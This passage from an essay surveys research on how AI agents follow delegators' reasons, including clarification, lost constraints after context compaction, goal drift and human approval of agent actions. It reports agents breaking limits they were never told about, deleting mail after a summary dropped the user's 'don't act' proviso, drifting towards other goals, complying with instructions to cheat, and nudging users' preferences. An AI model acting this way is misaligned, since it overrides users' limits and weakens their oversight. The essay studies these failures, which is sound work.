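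Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. In one formatting task, Pu and colleagues replaced the exact colour code for sky blue with "a specific shade of blue". Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the office task variants when they deleted details, but only 19.2% when they substituted vague phrases. They suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads the agent to a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail is easier to notice. If so, a delegator who hasn't decided something should say that she hasn't, rather than use a phrase that sounds like a decision.

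The agents also asked more or fewer questions depending on what they were told about the user's time. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. With no description, it asked 186 questions. It asked 266 when told the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Compared with giving no description, the 80 extra questions to the attentive user raised progress on the tasks by only 2.3 points, while asking the busy executive fewer questions lowered it by 6.6 points.

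This is favorable for tracking in a limited sense, because the delegator's wish not to be disturbed is one of her reasons and the model acted on it. But a short note in the prompt cut the number of questions by a third, from 186 to 124, and she may not have written it. A deployer who wants the product to feel effortless could add the note without telling her.

### Limits that nobody mentioned

Newer models have not solved the problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported 20,160 runs by five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software around a model. Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing.

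The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when the instructions were complete, 12.5% when the instructions left out the goal, and 19.4% when they left out the context. The delegator would at least notice most of these failures, because the work didn't get done.

She might not notice a failure caused by a missing constraint. When the instructions left out a limit on what the agent was allowed to do, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but they broke the limit in every run they finished. In one task, an agent could set the permissions on a folder correctly but use a forbidden source of credentials.

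A score of zero is harsh, since an agent can't obey a rule it has never seen, and the researchers had deliberately put restricted tools within its reach. Still, it could have asked, or left alone anything that looked sensitive. The agents seldom asked, and Huang, Li and colleagues advise users to state beforehand which actions an agent may take and which data it may access. A tester should check how the secretary agent did the job as well as what it produced, because a good letter of recommendation might draw on a confidential review that the leader never meant the agent to open.

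In this study, missing information did more damage than ambiguous information. This may be compatible with the finding about vague phrases, though the two results seem to conflict. The ambiguous versions in AM-Bench often gave the agent some usable information, such as a few possible goals to choose between, whereas "a specific shade of blue" gives it almost none. Also, nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the complete version of the task. On that estimate, agents did better with missing goals than with ambiguous ones (36.6% against 31.6%), which fits the idea that a plain gap is more likely to prompt a useful question. With missing constraints, the estimate rose only from zero to 3.2%.

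AM-Bench also measures inconsistency directly. Averaged over the incomplete versions, the smaller DeepSeek model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of tasks, but all three times on only 11%.

How often agents asked for clarification depended on the harness as well as the model. They asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs in one harness and in about 10% in the other three. The tester should therefore examine the whole product the delegator will use, because a model that asks sensibly in one product may not ask in another.

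### Well-sourced answers to a different question

An agent's guesses are especially hard to spot when the result is a long document. Deep research agents search the web or the scientific literature, often in many steps, and write a report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what real users leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and rephrased their questions until they were satisfied. In 176 cases the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Scope, such as a period or a population, was missing from 45% of the first questions, precise terminology from 37%, and preferences about the answer from 33%.

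Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three research benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. They graded every report against the original question. When all of this information was removed, scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Citation accuracy did not change significantly, so the reports were about as well supported as before, even though they answered a different question.

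On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of runs, and the other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, did so in 2% or fewer. The agents more often stated an assumption, in 6% to 51% of runs. In all but one combination of agent and benchmark, most runs showed no sign that the agent had noticed that information was missing. The prompts did not tell the agents that a request might be incomplete, which may have discouraged questions.

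In three of the four comparisons, scores fell further for agents that stated an assumption than for agents that noticed nothing missing. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps the agents overlooked may have been milder ones, which they could fill plausibly without trying. Still, stating an assumption on the first page of a long report doesn't make the rest useful to someone who meant something else.

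Two of Wen and colleagues' examples show how much depends on luck. One question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil removal. When they left out the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Another question asked how treatment with sodium hydroxide improves the ability of zeolite, a mineral, to purify biogas. They changed these terms to "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", but the agent still wrote about sodium hydroxide and zeolites, and its score went up. A user who had potassium hydroxide in mind could have sent the same vague question, and the agent could not have told the two users apart.

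When the questions were vague, more of the words in the agents' search queries came from neither the question nor anything the agents had read so far. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were basing their guesses on what they had learned in training. The agents also looked at more new documents but didn't make more use of them in later searches, so the extra searching did not make up for failing to ask for clarification.

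### Teaching agents to ask, and what questions cost

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the shortage of good questions to training, which mostly teaches models to answer questions rather than to judge when to ask one. By default, models tend to ask safe, generic questions that elicit little information.

Telling a model to ask more clarifying questions can make it perform worse. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used questions about financial tables. Some were ambiguous, for example because the table covered two years and the user hadn't said which one they meant. On a scale from 0 to 1, a small model scored 0.312 when it answered straight away, but 0.177 when it had to ask something first every time. When the model could choose, it asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

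Li and colleagues then trained it with two rewards. One measured how much the user's reply raised the probability a fixed copy of the model assigned to the correct answer. The other rewarded the model for asking for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and penalised it for failing to do so or for asking when the question was clear. The trained model scored 0.795 and asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions.

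It also asked about 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in this collection were ambiguous, so out of every hundred, the model would ask about roughly 14 that needed clarification and 22 that didn't. If a secretary agent handled forty letters an hour at the same rates, the leader would get about fourteen questions an hour, nine of them unnecessary, and would soon stop reading them carefully.

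Unnecessary questions can also harm the work itself. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied incomplete bug reports and found that as the number of questions grew, results levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of the questions. Few users could explain in what order a program's internal components run, for example, though most can say which version of Python they use.

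Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, Clariti, to ask about things that would help with the repair and that the user would know. A coding agent fixed 22.4% of the faults without asking and 41.6% with the full report. With Clariti's questions it fixed 36.8%, about as many as with GPT-5's. Clariti asked three questions on average, while GPT-5 asked five. When they trained Clariti without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed 24.4%, barely better than without asking. They think useless exchanges clutter the material the agent works from.

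Another approach, in *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes close to the counterfactual test. It stops an agent partway through a task and compares two continuations, one in which the agent is made to ask a particular question and one in which it carries on as it otherwise would. The value of the question is *g* = *Q* − *V*, where *Q* is the expected result after asking and *V* is the expected result when the agent isn't prompted to ask. If an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline, asking which airline the user prefers has no value, even though the answer reveals something about the user. Asking when the user has to arrive may be useful, because the answer could decide between the flights. Training a small model with this measure gave the best average score in all ten settings tested.

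CLEAT varies whether the agent asks while keeping the user's goal fixed, and the test with Jonas varies the goal while keeping the instruction fixed. A delegator needs both kinds of evidence, because an agent might ask an excellent question and then ignore the answer, or respond well to answers but rarely ask.

These results carry over only partly to the research leader. The simulated users always knew what they wanted, or could at least consult the original task, and they never tired of answering. She may find, when the agent asks, that she has no view. The benchmarks also reward agents only for meeting requirements that somebody wrote down for scoring. An agent trained this way could become very good at asking about budgets and deadlines but still overlook a duty of confidentiality, unless her own tests include it.

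### When the delegator prefers to stay vague

In the examples so far, the delegator wanted the agent to know her reasons, but people sometimes leave a reason unstated because they would rather not admit to it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a series of experiments on this. In the first, 597 participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned the reported number of cents for each roll, so they could cheat by reporting a higher number than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

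| Who reported, and how participants gave instructions | What participants did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| A program, by rules | Specified the number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program, by training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports, ranging from honest to always six | about 50% |
| A program, by a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

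A second study let 801 participants choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Someone who writes a rule to report a six after rolling a two has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get much the same result without describing it.

The exact figure of 15% depends on how one counts honesty. The researchers counted participants as honest only if they chose the extreme setting for accuracy, and counted those who stopped one notch short as partial cheats. But the main findings also held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they looked at the size of the reported numbers, so the method of instruction clearly made a large difference.

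None of these programs was a language model. In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary English, and about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating. That is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial, even though ordinary language leaves room for hints. Outside raters, however, judged 40% of the instructions dishonest. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right and added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

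The models also followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. When told to cheat fully in the die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents complied roughly 25–40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The four language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Current models may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the participant's instructions reduced cheating most.

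An agent that serves an unspoken dishonest wish may satisfy the tracking condition if any human motive counts as a reason. Suppose a participant turned the dial to profit because he wanted the money, and would have turned it to accuracy if he had wanted to be honest. The program's reports then depend on his wish, and he is in the same position as the commander whose weapon carries out a deliberate crime. On Veluwenkamp's view, by contrast, a wish for a few extra cents doesn't justify a false report, so the program is responding to the wrong thing.

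With the participant who would "not be too sad", we can't tell what the agent is responding to until we vary the instruction. A tester could remove the hint about money and run the task again. If the agent cheats only when the hint is there, it is tracking the wish behind the hint. If it cheats in both versions, the cheating comes from its own defaults and suits the participant only by coincidence. If it reports honestly in both, it is doing what he openly told it to do, not what he privately hoped for.

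The normative reading is better for deciding whether a delegation is acceptable. In the tax experiment, the money that participants kept back would have gone to the Red Cross, so an agent that more faithfully served their wish to keep it would leave the charity worse off. The broader reading is still useful afterwards, because it can show that a dishonest result was not an accident.

If the agent asked, "Should I report higher numbers than you rolled?", the participant could also no longer just hint at what they want. The difference between the rules and the dial suggests that many people would then choose to be honest, although Köbis and colleagues didn't test an agent that asks back. They recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions. An agenda that the delegator has to write and sign also makes that claim harder to make.

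However, a delegator who benefits from a vague instruction has little reason to test what the agent does with it. If the research leader tells her agent that she would be glad to hear less from students this month, she may not want to know how it handles a complaint. Her department could find out by sending a test complaint through a copy of the system, once with that sentence in the instructions and once without it.

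## Keeping the delegator's reasons in force over a long run

An agent that handles a vague instruction well on Monday may still be running on Thursday. By then the instruction may have dropped out of the text the model works from, or the delegator may want something else. A test on one meeting request is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave later in the week.

### How long agents work

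The best public models now succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported this figure in November for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). This task length was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

This figure, which METR calls a time horizon, measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation times skilled professionals on each task and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One can write the curve as *p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *β* sets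 how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The tasks are mostly self-contained software work, and the people METR times know about as much of the background as a new employee would.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

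A week of letters doesn't count as a long task on this measure. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the secretary agent may run all week without handling a letter that would take a person more than ten minutes. Tracking depends on how much happens between the instruction and the action. During that time the agent can lose the instruction, or its behaviour can drift towards another goal. The world can also change so that the instruction no longer serves its purpose, or the delegator can change her mind.

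### Losing the instruction

A language model works only from the text that its harness passes to it at each step, and the context window limits the length of that text. Long runs exceed this limit. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, context compaction. When the text nears the limit, typically at 90–95%, the harness asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation and continues from the summary. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this, and the summary may heavily compress even what the agent has just learned.

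*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether an agent still obeys a user's limits after its conversation has been summarised. A reported accident with a real mailbox prompted the experiment. The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails, and the user asked it to suggest deletions but added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions the agent deleted nothing before the harness summarised the conversation. Afterwards the user sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything, and in 30 sessions the agent deleted mail.

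The summary kept the proviso in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the other 75, the agent deleted mail in 28 and left it alone in 47. In those 47 sessions, the agent's restraint no longer depended on what the user had asked for, even though the outcome looked like a success. The agent tracked the user's wish no better than one that always books the earliest slot.

The agent in this experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. Stronger models may write better summaries, but they still lose a lot. Wang and colleagues also inserted limits into long chats, tool-using sessions and research runs, and found that the summarising methods they compared kept 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. Length made a large difference. In one collection, about 90% of the limits survived in conversations of 10,000 tokens (word fragments),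 and the share fell as conversations grew towards 100,000.

Salle and colleagues studied frontier models on tasks that run for hours. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet, or deriving its version from the original. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules, and about two were missing after the tenth. If every summary independently dropped a third of the remaining rules, fewer than one in fifty would survive ten summaries, but about one in three did. Either the first summary causes most of the loss, or some models keep the rules well throughout, and the study did find large differences between models.

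A delegator who looks only at results would probably not notice that instructions had been lost. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness summarised early and often or late and seldom. The agent could reread the half-finished program from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In recorded sessions with real users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Most of the research leader's agenda consists of instructions about how to work and what to leave alone, so summaries could drop them and her letters would still go out on time.

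Where she states a limit also matters. The design in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt in full after each summary, including any limits written in it. If she adds another limit by message on Wednesday, it is kept only if the summary includes it. In the harness that Salle and colleagues used, even the rules in the original task message were kept only if the summary included them. The leader should find out which of her instructions the product keeps verbatim, and include the agenda in them.

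An instruction can also lose its effect while it is still in the text. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes deletion by a summary from dilution, in which the model uses an instruction less as the conversation grows. A tester can find a deleted instruction by reading the summary, but has to look for dilution in the model's behaviour, by repeating the same request early and late in a run.

### Drifting towards another goal

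In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave the agent standing instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent it emails and news items that put pressure on it to pursue the opposite goal, but didn't order it to change. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without this pressure.

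When the instructions stated that the goal was profit, the four models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding that profit was the agent's only goal, and that it should ignore emissions, reduced drift significantly in every model. But this wasn't enough in a harder version, where the agent pursued profit for a while as a means to an end and then had to return to cutting emissions. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and longer profit phases made the drift worse. The agents were worse at selling the old, polluting stocks than at choosing the right new ones.

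Arike and colleagues investigated why agents drift from their instructions. Padding the conversation with meaningless text of the same length caused little drift, while filling it with examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies caused more. They take this as suggestive evidence that a model copies the pattern of its own earlier steps, and that distance from the instruction matters less.

Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, which showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when these newer models took over a run from the older GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In a second simulation, where agents ranked patients in an emergency room, most models recovered after taking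 over, so the effect depends heavily on the task. Current models may well do better again.

If imitation is the cause, the research leader has to watch for the agent repeating its own earlier behavior, as well as for outside pressure. Suppose she is at a conference on Monday and Tuesday, and the agent rightly turns away everyone who wants to see her. By Wednesday the conversation contains dozens of refusals, and the agent may keep refusing people even though the conference is over. Starting a fresh run from the agenda each morning would remove those examples, though none of these experiments tested this. It would also remove anything useful the agent had learned about her correspondents.

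### When the world or the delegator changes

An agent can remember and follow an instruction that no longer serves its purpose. The leader asks it to keep Thursday afternoon free because the funder is visiting, but on Wednesday the funder's office writes to postpone. If the agent keeps turning students away from Thursday afternoon, it is following her words but not her reason. To avoid this, it has to connect Wednesday's email with an instruction from two days earlier, which is harder if the summary records only that Thursday afternoon is blocked and omits the funder's visit. Both the summary and the agenda should therefore include the reason for each limit.

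A leader may change her mind without leaving any sign of it in the mailbox. Menon and colleagues tested a case in which the delegator does edit the instructions. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they changed the goal in its standing instructions to minimising emissions, without sending it a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers was good at switching. A leader who edits her agenda on Wednesday without telling the agent therefore can't assume that it has taken up the change. It seems sensible to announce the change in a message too, though the experiment didn't test whether that helps.

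### A week of defensible refusals

An agent's week of work can go wrong even if none of this happens. Baum and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that has a sound reason for declining each meeting, yet most of the people it turns down are students its owner is committed to supervising.

For example, the leader might have 18 half-hour slots in a week and receive 28 requests. One agent might fill the slots first come, first served, while another reserves eight for students until the day before.

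| Who asks | Requests | Usual notice | Meetings, first come, first served | Meetings, eight slots kept for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | 12 | A week | 11 | 6 |
| Administrators | 6 | Three days | 5 | 4 |
| Students | 10 | One day | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 28 | | 18 | 18 |

Both agents refuse ten requests. A proximal test checks whether the agent had no slot to give each person it refused. All ten refusals pass for both agents, so checking the letters one at a time would not distinguish them. A distal test checks whether the week as a whole respected the agenda, which puts supervising students first. The first agent fails because it accepted 20% of the students' requests and 89% of everyone else's. The second passes, having accepted 80% of the students' requests and 56% of the others.

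The counterfactual test leads to the same conclusion. If the leader rewrote the agenda to put collaborators first, the first-come agent would produce the same diary, because its bookings depend only on when people write.

Baum and colleagues describe a similar failure involving confidentiality. An agent that was not given the sample agenda's ban on sending manuscripts forwards an unpublished one to a colleague who asked for it and could give useful comments. It does the same for several others during the week. The leader might have allowed any one of these disclosures, but together they circulate the work more widely than her duty of confidentiality permits.

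The sample agenda's rule about students would catch the problem with the diary, since the agent must tell her once it has turned down two of them. But summaries tend to drop instructions about how to work, so the rule may be lost, along with the running count. A few lines of ordinary software could keep the count instead. The rule also depends on her having guessed that students would lose out. Comparing acceptance rates for every group of correspondents would take a little more work, but might reveal a pattern she had not guessed.

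### Monday's reasons or Thursday's

The tracking condition ties the agent's behaviour to the delegator's reasons, but it doesn't specify when she has to hold them. Suppose that on Monday the leader sets aside Friday morning for her students. On Thursday evening, tired and behind with a paper, she writes to the agent, "Clear my Friday." Both the plan and the later wish are hers, so the condition doesn't settle which one the agent should follow.

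The first reason to follow the delegator's wish on Thursday is that she has authority over the agent. It acts on her behalf, and she can withdraw or change its task, as Mateescu's account of legitimate delegation requires. She also knows more on Thursday than she did on Monday. An agent that kept to Monday's plan against her express instruction would put her past wishes above her current ones.

The case for Monday's plan draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose account of plans Baum and colleagues use to describe distal reasons. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that plans are useful because people don't reopen them at every moment. People don't have time to deliberate before each action, and others need to be able to rely on their plans. Three students may already have arranged to come in on Friday, for example. If the agent rearranged the leader's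 week to suit her every passing mood, she would lose much of the benefit of having planned it. Bratman allows that a serious new problem can justify reconsidering a plan. In later work on temptation, he suggests asking whether the person would look back and be glad to have kept to the plan. If the leader would regret on Monday that she had sent the students away, that counts in favour of seeing them.

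A lasting change in the delegator's values is harder to deal with than a passing mood. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there. An AI agent given instructions by a delegator whose values later change is in a similar position, but it would be rash to let it reason as she does. The nobleman explicitly asked his wife to hold out against him, and she knew him well enough to judge what the promise meant, whereas the agent has only a few lines of text. It should hold the delegator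 to an earlier decision only if she has asked it to and has said how she can release herself from that decision.

Favouring the delegator's later reasons is also risky, because the agent may help to produce them. An agent judged by whether it satisfies what people want at the end can do better by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways of defining success when preferences change, and finds that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. A secretary agent that tells the leader every Friday how many hours she saved by seeing fewer students might gradually persuade her to prefer seeing fewer, and would then be tracking a preference it had helped to create.

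If only normative reasons count, as Veluwenkamp holds, the date matters less. The delegator's duty to the students holds on both days, and a postponed visit gives her no reason to keep Thursday free, even if she still believes it will happen that day. This settles some cases, but not those in which she merely prefers something different.

For most delegations, a modest rule seems good enough. The agent follows the latest instruction the delegator has actually given, and doesn't act on a guess that she has changed her mind. If a new instruction would break arrangements that other people rely on, the agent names them and asks once: "This cancels three student meetings. Shall I go ahead?" A new instruction that narrows what the agent may do should normally take effect without a question. The delegator keeps the authority to change her plans, and the agent's question reminds her of what she promised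 earlier.

### Four checks and how each one fails

The delegator can put an end date on the permissions she grants, have the harness repeat her limits, review the run at set times, or withdraw the agent's authority.

| Check | Cost | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | She has to renew it, and work stops if she forgets | She renews it from habit, without asking whether the reason still holds |
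| Restated limit | Someone has to keep the list current | The harness repeats a limit that she has since dropped, or the agent breaks it anyway |
| Scheduled review | Her time | It comes after the harm, or she reads single letters and misses the pattern |
| Revocation | Unfinished work and broken arrangements | She learns too late that she needs it, or earlier actions stay in effect |

The evidence is best for restating limits. When the user in the inbox experiment repeated the proviso straight after the summary, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Wang and colleagues built a component that picks out a user's limits, stores them separately from the summary and adds them back after each compaction. It kept over 90% of the limits, and in multiple-choice tests the model then chose the permitted action 93–96% of the time. The remaining failures are a good reason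 to enforce the most serious limits through permissions.

Storing instructions so that they aren't lost makes changes of mind harder to handle. If the leader sets a limit on Monday and lifts it on Thursday, the store will keep repeating it after Thursday. Wang and colleagues define a limit as holding until the user revises or revokes it or until its scope ends, so the store should record the scope and date of each entry and let the leader delete it.

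Expiry dates suit permissions, such as "you may accept invitations for me", better than prohibitions, such as "don't write to journalists". When a permission expires, the agent can do less, but when a prohibition expires, it can do more without anyone having decided that it should. The software should also enforce the date, because a date written in a message can be lost when the message is summarized.

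Of these checks, only reviews are suited to finding patterns the leader didn't foresee, provided she looks at the week as a whole. Baum and colleagues want the people the agent affects to contribute as well, and a student who has had three refusals may spot the problem before the leader does. A review on Friday would come after all eight refusals. Daily reviews would catch the trend sooner, but they take more time, and she may begin to approve whatever she sees. Baum and colleagues also suggest trying agendas out in simulation. She could run a draft agenda on a copy of last month's mail to find some problems before the agent starts.

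The leader can revoke the agent's authority fastest by removing its access to her mailbox and diary, since a message telling it to stop works only if the agent retains and follows it. Removing access doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In the investment experiments, agents that had returned to the right goal often still held on to the old stocks. Similarly, if an agent loses its authority on Thursday, every invitation it accepted on Monday still stands. The leader needs a list of those commitments so that she can decide which to keep.

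## Placing approvals and interruptions where a person can judge

Many products have a person approve an agent's actions in advance instead of relying on revocation afterwards. The research leader could make her secretary agent show her every letter and wait for her click before sending it. But her click makes the agent respond to her reasons only if she would have refused a letter that went against them, and it adds to her understanding of the agent only if she takes in what she is approving.

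### How much people notice

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents may ask hundreds of times a day for permission to run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Neither figure measures how carefully people read the requests or plans. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

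People's responses to a command they ought to refuse are more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well in long sessions.

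Testers refused only six commands that the software check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that testers had approved. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had little to lose if a command destroyed something, so they may well have read less carefully than people do at work. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who was left, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic makes the product and published the result to support a change in its default settings. The 89% figure doesn't measure how many harmless commands the check would block. A gap this wide probably wouldn't disappear in another setting, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people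 notice danger in work they care about.

For a single run, these rates matter most when an agent proposes several dangerous steps. If it proposes three, and each has an independent chance *p* of being stopped, the chance of stopping all three is *p*³.

| Who checks | Chance of stopping each step | Average number that get through | Chance of stopping all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at the average rate | 13.6% | 2.6 | 0.25% |
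| A person, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 2.85 | 0.01% |
| The automated check | 89% | 0.33 | 70% |

The outcomes are probably not independent. Someone who spots one bad command may read the next more carefully, and a check that misses one kind of command will tend to miss it again. In the extreme case, stopping one command would mean stopping all three, so the chance of stopping all three would be *p*. At the average rates, a person would stop all three in between 0.25% and 13.6% of such runs, and the check would do so in 70% to 89%. The check is far better, but it could still let a dangerous command through in up to three of every ten such runs.

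### Why people approve what they should refuse

People who see many similar requests begin to approve them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It compares two guards, one that refers five actions to a person and one that refers hundreds. The second gives the person more chances to object, but by the three-hundredth request they may be clicking automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that attackers may come to cause this fatigue on purpose.

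Other people turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

People can judge an action better when they know what it would do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. Participants who decided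 on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. The plain wording may not fully explain this result, because the sessions lasted only about eleven minutes and more than a third of the requests should have been refused.

In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were then asked about. This group blocked only about 40% overall, but the comparison is weaker because Yan added some of its members after random assignment had ended. All three groups reported feeling in control.

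This is awkward for the research leader, whose agenda contains several instructions to "ask me". Such an instruction shows that a matter is important to her, but her decision still depends on what she thinks when the request arrives. It would be better to write "never" where she already knows that is her answer, as she does about sending manuscripts.

Even people who investigate before they approve can miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's work, but didn't produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their success in finding defects varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed.

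### Whether experienced users monitor better or check less

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of the company's coding agent changes with experience. Newer users let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and these users interrupted around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

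Anthropic suggests that experienced users still oversee agents, but do so by watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong rather than approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reaches the less favorable conclusion that these users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

Interruption rates alone can't settle this, because they don't show how many mistakes went unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. Many interruptions also had little to do with oversight. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had enough help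 to carry on alone.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a November survey of 203 developers that gives the sceptics some support. Developers who granted their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. Careful code review didn't reliably carry over to approving actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest.

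The same developers most often stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These are self-reports, but they suggest that both readings could be partly right. With experience, people may get better at noticing that a run is going wrong while paying less attention to individual actions. They would then be more likely to catch a misunderstood task, but could still miss a single command that deletes the wrong data in a run that otherwise looks fine.

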